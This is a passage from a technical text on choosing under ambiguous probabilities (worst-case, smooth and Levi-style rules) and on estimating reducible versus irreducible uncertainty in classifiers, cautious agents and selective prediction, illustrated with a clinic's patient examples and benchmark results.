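Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagined two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the chosen colour. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with known contents. No single prior fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must give red a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, and the same preference when betting on black requires a probability below 1/2 for black, but the two probabilities must sum to one.

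Ellsberg tried such bets on leading economists and statisticians. Some, including L. J. Savage, kept their preferences even after seeing that these choices violated Savage's own axioms, which imply that a rational person maximises expected utility under one prior. Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

Patient A is like the known urn, and patient B, whose carrier rate is disputed, is like the unknown one. Ambiguity differs from reducible uncertainty. If a large survey had established a carrier rate of 2/3, a genetic test could still remove all the uncertainty about B, but there would be no ambiguity, so the rules below would treat her like A.

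### Four rules for patient B

The table gives the expected loss of each action for B at three carrier rates, with ε = 0.35.

| Action | Rate 0.4 | Rate 2/3 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a response | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Predict no response | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Abstain | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

A Bayesian who settles on 2/3 predicts a response. Predicting a response is better than abstaining at any rate above 0.65.

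**Worst-case expected loss.** Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a set of priors C and judged each action by its lowest expected utility over that set. In terms of losses, she picks the action a that minimises

max over priors p in C of [ expected loss of a under p ]

For B, the largest expected loss is 0.6 for one prediction, 0.8 for the other and 0.35 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. One of the axioms is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. In Ellsberg's example, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. Similarly, although a Bayesian never gains by tossing a coin, the worst-case rule would favour a toss between the two predictions if the model had to answer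 for B, because the toss has an expected loss of 0.5 at every carrier rate.

**Smooth ambiguity aversion.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each prior a weight μ(p) and average over the priors after applying a curved function to the expected utilities. With the exponential function that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant ambiguity aversion, the score to minimise is

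(1/k) · ln Σ_p μ(p) · exp(k · expected loss under p)

A larger k means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The score approaches the ordinary Bayesian average as k approaches zero, and the worst case as k grows without limit. Suppose the clinic puts a weight of 1/3 on a carrier rate of 0.4 and 2/3 on a rate of 0.8, giving an average rate of 2/3. The score for predicting a response is then 0.342 at k = 0.5, 0.371 at k = 2 and 0.494 at k = 10, and the model should abstain once k exceeds about 0.9. For patient A the score is 0.333 at every k, so the model should always answer.

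**Keeping the status quo.** Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. The person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior in their set, and keeps the status quo unless they prefer something else. If abstaining is the status quo, the model should abstain for B, because answering is worse at rates below 0.65. If the clinic's existing practice is to predict a response, the model should predict a response for B, because abstaining is worse at rates above 0.65.

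Bewley acknowledges that this inertia is an extra assumption, not a consequence of rationality. It does answer the objection that someone who cannot rank her options could lose money by trading in a circle. If she chose arbitrarily between them, she might pay to swap one option for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first. With inertia, she swaps only when the new option is better under every prior, so she cannot end up where she started with less money.

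**E-admissibility.** In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) describes a rule that an option is admissible only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the distributions. For B, predicting a response and abstaining are both admissible, but predicting no response is not. The rule does not choose between the first two. According to *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007), Levi breaks such ties by considering security. If that means choosing the admissible option with the best worst case, the model should abstain.

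If abstaining is the status quo and has a fixed loss ε, Bewley's rule and the worst-case rule agree about whether to answer, because a prediction is better than abstaining under every prior exactly when its largest expected loss is below ε. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) prove a more general connection in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They consider a person who can justify to others only the preferences that hold under all her priors, but who has to decide anyway. If she takes a certain payoff whenever she cannot justify choosing an uncertain option over it, her choices follow the worst-case rule. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this much caution is extreme.

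The worst-case rule and Levi's criterion disagree when the loss from abstaining rises to ε = 0.55. The worst-case rule chooses abstaining because its worst case is better than that of either prediction. Levi's criterion excludes it because it is not the best action at any carrier rate, since predicting the more likely outcome is wrong at most half the time. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these two rules with a third, maximality, which excludes an option only if some single alternative is better under every prior. Maximality would allow abstaining, since neither prediction is better than abstaining at every rate. If the model could choose its prediction by tossing a coin, all three rules would exclude abstaining, because the coin's expected loss is 0.5 at every rate, which is less than 0.55.

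### Classifiers that return several labels

A classifier can also use Levi's criterion to abstain partially. It keeps a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, and returns every label that is most probable under at least one of them. Suppose two models assign three diagnoses the probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). The classifier returns the first two diagnoses, which is more useful to a doctor than no answer.

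For patient B, it returns both "response" and "no response", which amounts to abstaining. For a patient whose chance of responding is between 0.55 and 0.80, it returns only "response", even though that could be wrong 45% of the time. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule, this method abstains only when the best answer differs between models, however high the probability of error is under each model.

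In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks should output sets or intervals of probabilities. They object that a Bayesian posterior can look much the same whether the learner has weak evidence or none. For example, the usual 1/52 chance of drawing the ace of spades assumes a complete standard deck, but an unfamiliar deck might have missing or duplicate cards. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, networks with set-based outputs recognised images unlike the training data better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did, and offered a better combination of accuracy and calibration.

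These tests did not measure losses from decisions. Manchingal and colleagues also describe reducing a credal set to the single distribution at its centre so that it can be compared with other methods. A classifier that used that distribution to decide when to abstain would be using Chow's rule again.

### Agents that plan for the worst

An agent needs something safe to do when it declines to act on its own judgement. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent selects world-models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

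Suppose an agent is considering an unfamiliar action, and four world-models disagree about how likely it is to cause harm.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight divided by the total weight down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The new action's average chance of harm is 0.054. If a familiar action has a 0.10 chance of harm under every model, an agent that only wants to avoid harm and uses the average should try the new action. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps models 1 to 3, under which the new action's chance of harm is at worst 0.30, so it chooses the familiar action. At β = 0.85, it keeps only models 1 and 2 and chooses the new action.

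Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a way to learn. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. In the example, with β = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for avoiding harm, the agent's worst-case value is 0.90. If the sampled mentor would achieve 0.97 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is 3.5%. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, averages over its uncertainty instead of using a worst case.

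Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for a suitable class of world-models and a high enough β, the agent is very unlikely ever to be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers never thought to list that event. The proofs require the true world to be among the agent's models, and the exact calculations are intractable in general.

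Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a related idea to block individual actions. Their guardrail keeps each theory whose ratio in the last column of the table is at least α, then uses the highest chance of harm under any of them. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, this value is an upper bound on the true chance of harm at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

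The bound for the unfamiliar action is 0.90 at α = 0.01 and 0.30 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.1 it falls to 0.02, below the Bayesian average of 0.054, because the guardrail has discarded both theories that predict serious harm. A worst case over too few theories can therefore be less cautious than an average over all of them.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions whose rewards depended on an unknown string of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a set limit ended the game in an explosion. The guardrail blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior average.

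The game had 1,024 possible strings with equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. The test also favoured the Bayesian average, because the strings were drawn from the same distribution the agent used as its prior. It therefore could not show how the methods compare when the prior is wrong, which is the case the extra caution is meant for. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories that fit even a very large dataset might still classify harmless actions as harmful.

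### Asking for help before an irreparable error

Average performance can be misleading when a single mistake is catastrophic. An agent that is 99% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and let it ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of questions and the shortfall from the mentor's performance can approach zero over time.

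*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. The agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient, even though some errors are irreparable. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Because the agent decides whether to ask by how familiar the situation is, it asks when it lacks knowledge rather than whenever outcomes are random. These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they offer little protection in situations the mentor can't handle either.

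### When free information makes matters worse

A set of priors can become wider after new evidence, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose patients A and B have both taken the drug, their outcomes are independent, and the clinic has to predict A's. A free report will reveal only whether the two outcomes match, like the sensor in Young's example of two coin tosses. Before the report, A's chance of having responded is exactly 2/3. If p is B's carrier rate, Bayes' rule gives A's chance after the report as

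2p / (1 + p) if the outcomes match, and 2(1 − p) / (2 − p) if they differ

| | A's chance of response at p = 0.4 | At p = 2/3 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Outcomes match | 0.571 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| Outcomes differ | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Before the report, the worst-case rule favours predicting a response for A, with an expected loss of 0.333. After either result, the worst-case expected loss of predicting a response exceeds 0.35, so the model abstains. The clinic knows in advance that the report will lead it to abstain, and it would accept up to 0.017 in extra expected loss to avoid receiving it. Good's theorem does not apply to a clinic that uses the worst-case rule. It does apply to a Bayesian who assumes a carrier rate of 2/3. She would predict a response after a match and abstain after a mismatch, which lowers her expected loss from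 0.333 to 0.267.

The example also shows inconsistency over time. Before the report, the best worst-case plan includes predicting a response after a match, but the clinic abandons that plan when a match arrives. It could avoid this by committing to the plan in advance, if it can make itself follow through. Another remedy is to enlarge the original set of priors so that the worst case before the report already allows for the worst case after each result. Such sets, which economists call rectangular, work only if information arrives in a fixed order. In this example, the enlarged set would discard the clinic's precise knowledge about A and lower A's worst-case chance of response to 0.444, so the model would abstain from the start.

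### Which priors belong in the set

The decision for B depends only on the lower end of the range. If the lowest credible carrier rate were 0.66 instead of 0.4, the worst-case rule would favour answering. Changing the upper end from 0.8 to 0.99 would make no difference. One outlying survey can therefore determine the decision, and experts often disagree widely. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk and got estimates from 25% to 53%.

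Klibanoff and colleagues add that the worst-case rule does not separate an agent's beliefs from its caution. A wide set of priors may mean that the clinic knows little or that it is very cautious, and we cannot tell which from its decisions alone. A set of priors may also fail to shrink as evidence accumulates. If each prior puts all its probability on one carrier rate, genetic tests on a thousand other patients will not change any of them, however badly some fit the results. The agents described above avoid this by weighting their theories, so those that predict poorly eventually drop out.

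### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian who doubts her prior can represent that doubt with a hierarchical prior, which is a probability distribution over priors, such as the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the two carrier rates. She averages over it, as she would with any other uncertainty about models, and predicts a response for B. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a symmetry argument for Ellsberg's case. Nothing favours red over black in the unknown urn, so a symmetric prior gives each a probability of 1/2, and the two urns are equally good.

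If the clinic still feels that B's case is riskier than A's, the Bayesian asks what harm it has in mind and adds that harm to the loss function. Suppose there are 1,000 patients like B. Predicting a response for all of them leads to about 600 errors if the carrier rate is 0.4 and about 200 if it is 0.8. For 1,000 patients like A, it leads to about 333 errors. If harm grows with the square of the average loss, answering for B's group has an expected harm of 0.147 and abstaining has a harm of 0.123, so the Bayesian abstains. Answering for A's group has an expected harm of about 0.111, so she answers.

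This calculation has the same form as the smooth rule, with a square in place of the exponential. An ordinary Bayesian treating many patients can therefore have reason to dislike ambiguity, because errors can occur together. That reason disappears for a single patient with a fixed loss for each error. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides axioms for smooth ambiguity aversion and studies the case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities.

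Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the symmetry of the urns is misleading, because most practical questions have no symmetry that could supply a prior. They report an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a Bayesian who is asked for a belief can never answer "I don't know". If she has no good reason for her weights, basing an important decision on them may not be rational. For B, the clinic should answer only if the weight on the higher carrier rate is above 0.625, and a clinic with conflicting surveys may be unable to tell whether that weight should be 0.6 or 0.65. Manchingal and colleagues accept that hierarchical priors might address some of their objections, but say that these priors require a great deal of computation in complex problems.

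The Bayesian can answer that the limits of a set are just as arbitrary as her weights, and that a small error in the weights adds little to the average loss when the options are nearly equal. Defenders of the worst-case rule worry less about the average than about the possibility that the carrier rate is 0.4, where answering has an expected loss 0.25 higher than abstaining. If the rate is 0.8, however, following the rule and abstaining has an expected loss 0.15 higher than answering.

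Measuring the carrier rate would settle the disagreement about B. With the clinic's weights, learning which rate is right would reduce the expected loss per patient from 0.333 to 0.25, or by about 83 units over 1,000 patients. But an agent facing an irreparable error cannot safely measure the risk by trying the action, so the methods of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues depend on a mentor.

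## How well the two kinds can be measured

For patients A, B and C, the clinic could calculate the reducible part E exactly, because the examples listed every candidate model and its weight. A developer who trains a neural network has only an approximate posterior, and so can only estimate E, possibly wrongly. The regret rule depends on that estimate, while Chow's rule needs only a good estimate of the total, T.

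### Why one label per case is not enough

The natural way to test an estimate of E is to compare it with the true regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true outcome probabilities. Most datasets record only one outcome per case, which isn't enough to determine those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 1/2 each for two photographs. People are evenly divided about the first, while everyone calls the second a cat. Under log loss, the model loses one bit on each photograph, whichever label the dataset contains. Its true regret is zero on the first and one bit on the second, but one label per photograph isn't enough to show the difference.

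Paplhám and colleagues therefore used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture, and treated the distribution of their answers as the true one. If 90% of people call an image a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.42 bits under log loss, 0.245 under Brier loss and zero under 0-1 loss. The choice of loss also affects how methods rank. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images, rankings by regret under two different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

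If 90% of all people would call an image a cat, the share in a sample of fifty labels will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The measured regret includes errors from a network that is too simple or badly trained, as well as errors from a shortage of data.

### Different tests favour different methods

Without repeated labels, researchers judge estimates of E by their performance on other tasks. In out-of-distribution detection, the estimate should be higher for inputs unlike the training data. In active learning, it should identify useful examples to label. Paplhám and colleagues compared these tasks with a direct test of regret for fourteen methods, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. In the regret test, a method abstains on the images with the highest estimates of E, and its score depends on the average true regret on the rest.

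The table shows how closely the ranking of methods by regret matched their ranking on each of the other tasks. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and the second is for very different ones.

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
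|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Specialised image sets, such as plankton and trees (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL, guesses of people's ages from photographs | 0.64 and 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Chance does not explain the low values on CIFAR-10H, since repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave a correlation of 0.93. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting poor predictions call for different scores. The best detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the ratio of how common an input is among unfamiliar cases to how common it is in the training data. That ratio does not depend on the loss function or on how well the model predicts. For example, a clinic's model might be accurate for patients from a new region whose records look unusual, and inaccurate for a type of patient the clinic sees every day.

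In active learning, a new label is useful to the extent that it improves predictions on other cases. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that methods chose better examples to label using total uncertainty than using epistemic uncertainty on two tabular datasets. In earlier simulations by Bickford Smith and colleagues, mutual information did better than total entropy, so neither score is reliably better.

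The correlation of 0.96 with selective prediction is weak evidence that estimates of E are accurate, because it mostly reflects the data. On CIFAR-10H, ranking the images by true total loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by true regret, with a correlation of 0.99. Any score that found the images with high expected loss would therefore also find those with high avoidable loss, even if it couldn't separate avoidable from unavoidable loss.

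Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on Treeversity#6, a collection of tree images. When they used one label per image, regret made up 59% of the true loss, and the rankings by regret and by selective prediction correlated at 0.98. Training on the full distribution of people's answers brought the networks' probabilities closer to the truth. Regret then fell to 23% of the loss, and the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25. The regret ranking remained stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between seeds.

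A method with accurate estimates of both parts could weight them to suit any limits on loss and regret, as the theorem on weighted scores shows. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far real methods fall short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than a random order. On most of their datasets, one true score was nearly optimal for every combination, so those datasets could not show whether having two estimates helps. On Treeversity#6 and another dataset, Pig, two estimates could have helped, but the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates narrowed the gap by only 9% and 4% respectively, compared with its best single estimate, leaving gaps of 0.28 and 0.40. These figures are medians over methods, and the researchers chose the weights on the test data, which favours the weighted sums.

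### The dispute over correlated estimates

Another way to judge a split is to check whether its two parts vary separately. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen methods, twelve of which produce a second-order distribution that the log-loss formula can split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the estimates of A and E was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates capture the same thing.

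They accepted that some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models get less practice with them. To estimate the inevitable part, they compared people's disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic estimates, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score from an ordinary network's predictions and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features in the network lie from those of the training images.

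Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true parts can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H the correlation between them is 0.87, not far below the correlation between the estimates that Mucsányi and colleagues criticised on CIFAR-10. If a network errs mostly on images that people find ambiguous, accurate estimates of A and E will rise and fall together. But on the specialised image sets, the true correlation was at most 0.62.

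The low correlation between one pair of scores does not show that they measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, since one score could be measuring something else. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted images in the benchmark, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), including Mucsányi, kept the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated new numerical outcomes from a known prior with known noise, so they could calculate the correct posterior. The true noise variance and posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42. The methods' estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had correlations between 0.33 and 0.57, except for one method that uses boosted decision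 trees, which had a correlation of 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues concluded that, judged against posterior variance, the excess correlation is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported.

They also found that a low excess correlation did not make the estimates accurate. Across 17 methods, the correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part. Estimates of the two parts can still vary together when they come from different techniques. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different techniques and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates for one of its Bayesian networks. Nobody knows the true correlation for wildfires, so that figure alone does not show that the estimates are wrong.

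### Errors that disagreement does not reveal

Most estimates of E measure disagreement among plausible models, so they omit any error the models share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain how such a bias distorts both parts of the split. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has a true noise variance of 1, and every network in an ensemble predicts a value that is 3 units too high. The average squared distance between the outcomes and the prediction is then

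1 + 3² = 10

A network that learns its noise level from its errors will estimate it at about 10. The networks agree with one another, so the variance between them is zero. The ensemble therefore gives A = 10 and E = 0, but the irreducible part is 1 and the regret is 9.

The total is still correct in this example, so Chow's rule would give the right decision. Under the regret rule, the model would answer with an avoidable error of 3 units, and a developer might conclude that a better model could not help.

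Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where there is almost no noise. Their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations there and gave a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one. They attribute the bias to regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Bias can therefore arise even when the network is flexible enough to represent the true curve.

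The known posteriors in the study by Wizgall and colleagues make it possible to measure this omission. Under squared error, the expected regret of a trained model is

posterior variance + (model's prediction − posterior mean)²

Both terms use the correct posterior. Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the first term more closely than the sum of the two, so the estimates tended to miss errors in the model's own prediction.

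Disagreement can also understate the variance. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. A deep ensemble captured the variation between networks trained on the same data, but not the variation between datasets. The other methods they tested also underestimated the full variance, including ensembles in which each member trains on a different resample of the data. They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately.

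Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, identify a limit set by the size of the ensemble. Mutual information measures how much an outcome would reveal about which member is right, so with M equally weighted members it cannot exceed log M, which is 2.32 bits for five members. This limit has no effect on a yes-or-no prediction, where mutual information is at most one bit anyway. With 1,000 classes, however, an ensemble of five could reach the limit on a moderately unfamiliar input and be unable to give a higher value to a very unfamiliar one.

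The problem is more serious when all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose a drug works in 95% of adults, and nobody has tried it on children. Networks trained only on adults might all give a child a 0.95 chance of responding. E would be near zero and T would be only 0.05 under 0-1 loss, even if the drug never worked in children. Unlike the bias in the blood pressure example, this error would make Chow's rule fail as well as the regret rule.

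Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. Total entropy tended to be high for the house numbers, but estimates of epistemic uncertainty were not systematically higher for them than for the CIFAR-10 images. They argue that developers should also model the distribution of inputs, which would show, for example, that a child is unlike anyone in the training data. That would be a reason for caution, but an input's rarity does not show how wrong the prediction is.

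### Checking disagreement against outcomes

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues that although bias may prevent a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a developer can still test whether to trust particular predictions. His criterion, epistemic calibration, considers all cases that receive the same set of probabilities from the candidate models. It requires the share of positive outcomes among those cases to equal the average of the probabilities.

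For patients like C, the models give 7/12 and 3/4, so two thirds of these patients should respond. Hoarau shows that the criterion is equivalent to a condition on the variance. If f is the share who respond, then

average of (f − each model's probability)² = variance of the probabilities + (f − their mean)²

The left side equals the variance only if f equals the mean. For patient C the variance is 0.007. If only half of patients like her responded, the left side would be 0.035, and we could detect the error from the difference.

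Hoarau proves that if a model meets this criterion, the amount of disagreement provides no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. The earlier example of 900 patients fails this criterion, because patients with the same predicted probability responded more often when the candidate models agreed.

However, the criterion does not test whether the split is right. Suppose a model describes a group of patients as like B, certain either to respond or not to, when their responses are really a matter of chance, like A's. If two thirds of them respond, the model is epistemically calibrated even though it has labelled all of their irreducible uncertainty as reducible.

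In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on simple simulated data that suited its assumptions. On CIFAR-10 it was among the worst of the methods the criterion was designed for, while dropout did fairly well. The test currently covers only yes-or-no outcomes. It also groups cases by the predictions of every model in an ensemble, so the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the ensemble.

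### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

A clinic that only wants to refuse the right cases may not need the split at all. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model with an ideal version of itself that answers all the cases it gets right before any that it gets wrong. If the model's accuracy on all cases is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

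1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The five-group model described earlier is right in 84% of all cases. At 80% coverage, the ideal version would make no mistakes. The real one is right 90% of the time, so the gap is 0.10. If chance causes those errors, no confidence score could close the gap, because the model already answers the groups in order of risk.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

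| Source of the gap | What it covers | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that no model could avoid given the inputs | Repeated labels, training that tolerates label errors |
| Limited model | Extra errors compared with the best possible predictions | A more flexible model |
| Ranking | Answering riskier cases while refusing safer ones | Ensembles, a score trained to detect errors |
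| Finite sample | Chance variation in the measured accuracy | More validation data |
| Training and shift | Incomplete optimisation, changes in the inputs | Better optimisation, reweighting or adapting to new data |

Of these, only noise is irreducible. The other sources have different remedies, which a single value of E would not distinguish.

The published formula for the limited-model term needs a correction. It compares the probability that the model is right with the probability of one particular class, so the term is zero for a model that always predicts that class. Suppose a model does this and the class occurs at random in 10% of cases. At 10% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the real accuracy is 0.1, a gap of 0.9, but the terms for noise, model and ranking add up to only 0.1. If the model term instead measures how many more errors the model makes than the best possible predictor,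 it adds 0.8, and the sum is again at least as large as the gap. The terms still overlap, because a poor ranking brings more errors into the answered set and so also raises the noise and model terms. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the gap, and the terms do not give exact shares of it.

The experiments varied one source at a time. On simulated data with two crescent-shaped classes, adding noise lowered accuracy at each level of coverage, and replacing a small neural network with logistic regression widened the gap. More powerful networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

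Rabanser and Papernot then tried to reduce the gap by improving the confidence scores. As with the risk scores for AI agents, rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order cannot help. Temperature scaling, a common method that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, predictions of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.58, 0.42, 0) have top probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58, but at a temperature of 2 these become 0.46 and 0.54, which reverses their order. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the gap most.

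The ensemble's advantage came from better average predictions and did not depend on separating the two kinds of uncertainty. In the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, an ordinary single network was also highly competitive at selective prediction on ImageNet, while evidential networks, which learn to output a second-order distribution directly, did consistently worse. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise found that only a few of the methods they tested were better than an ordinary network at deciding when to abstain.

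### When the inputs change

These results may not carry over to new conditions. As Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more severely, a typical network's accuracy fell below 25%, but its uncertainty scores still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the scores deteriorated along with the accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider variety of images may explain the difference. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to the ideal classifier grew as corruption increased on CIFAR-10, and also when they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital outside its training data.

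A fixed threshold may no longer be right even if the ranking stays the same. If every group's probability of error doubled in the five-group example, the ranking would not change, but the error rate at 60% coverage would rise from 6% to 12%.

Passing one shift test does not guarantee passing another. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and checked whether the models' epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. The table shows how often a random red wine received a higher estimate than a random white one, where 50% is chance. For the second column, they matched the wines by distance from the training data.

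| Method | All wines | Wines matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 97% | 67% |
| Network with a Gaussian-process output layer | 98% | 55% |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 98% | 53% |

The two Gaussian-process methods were the most accurate in the main benchmark, but they barely detected the matched red wines. A classifier trained to tell red from white still ranked 95% of the matched pairs correctly, so the measurements contained enough information to distinguish them. A test on one obvious shift would have missed this weakness.

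### What a user can check

Data from outside the training set can reveal some kinds of bias. In the blood pressure example, the errors are all in the same direction. Over 100 patients, noise alone would typically produce an average error of about 0.1 units, far less than the 3 units caused by bias. Checking groups of patients separately matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. Test data from another hospital are more informative than a random sample of the original records, which may have the same omissions as the training data.

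A developer can also train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot show that if the second model identifies them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. A simpler check, similar to Hoarau's test, is to take cases with the same predicted probability and see whether outcomes differ between those where an ensemble's members agree and those where they disagree. If outcomes differ, the disagreement contains information that the predicted probability does not.

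Shift tests should include the kinds of change the model will face, such as new equipment, another patient population or missing measurements. For each change, the developer should check the error rate at the threshold in use, as well as the ranking.

A developer needs repeated labels to check the split between irreducible variance and regret. For yes-or-no questions, two independent labels per case are enough to estimate the average split under squared error. If the true probability of "yes" is p, two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the irreducible variance. If the labels differ in 240 of 1,000 cases, the average irreducible variance is therefore about 0.12. A model with an average squared error of 0.15 on those cases would have an average regret of about 0.03. Testing whether a method finds the particular cases with high regret takes many more labels per case.

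Repeated labels can also mislead when they record opinions instead of outcomes. A panel of doctors who had not seen patient B's genotype might split two to one over whether she would respond. Their disagreement would count as irreducible uncertainty, even though a genetic test would remove it.

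## Language models that should say they do not know

A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of outcomes or abstain. A language model produces text, so it can also ask a question, search for the answer, correct a false assumption or state a probability. The most useful reply depends on why the model can't simply answer.

### Reasons for not answering

Suppose a doctor asks a language model five questions about a drug.

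| Question | Difficulty | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| What share of patients responded in the first trial? | The model never learned this fact | Look it up, or decline |
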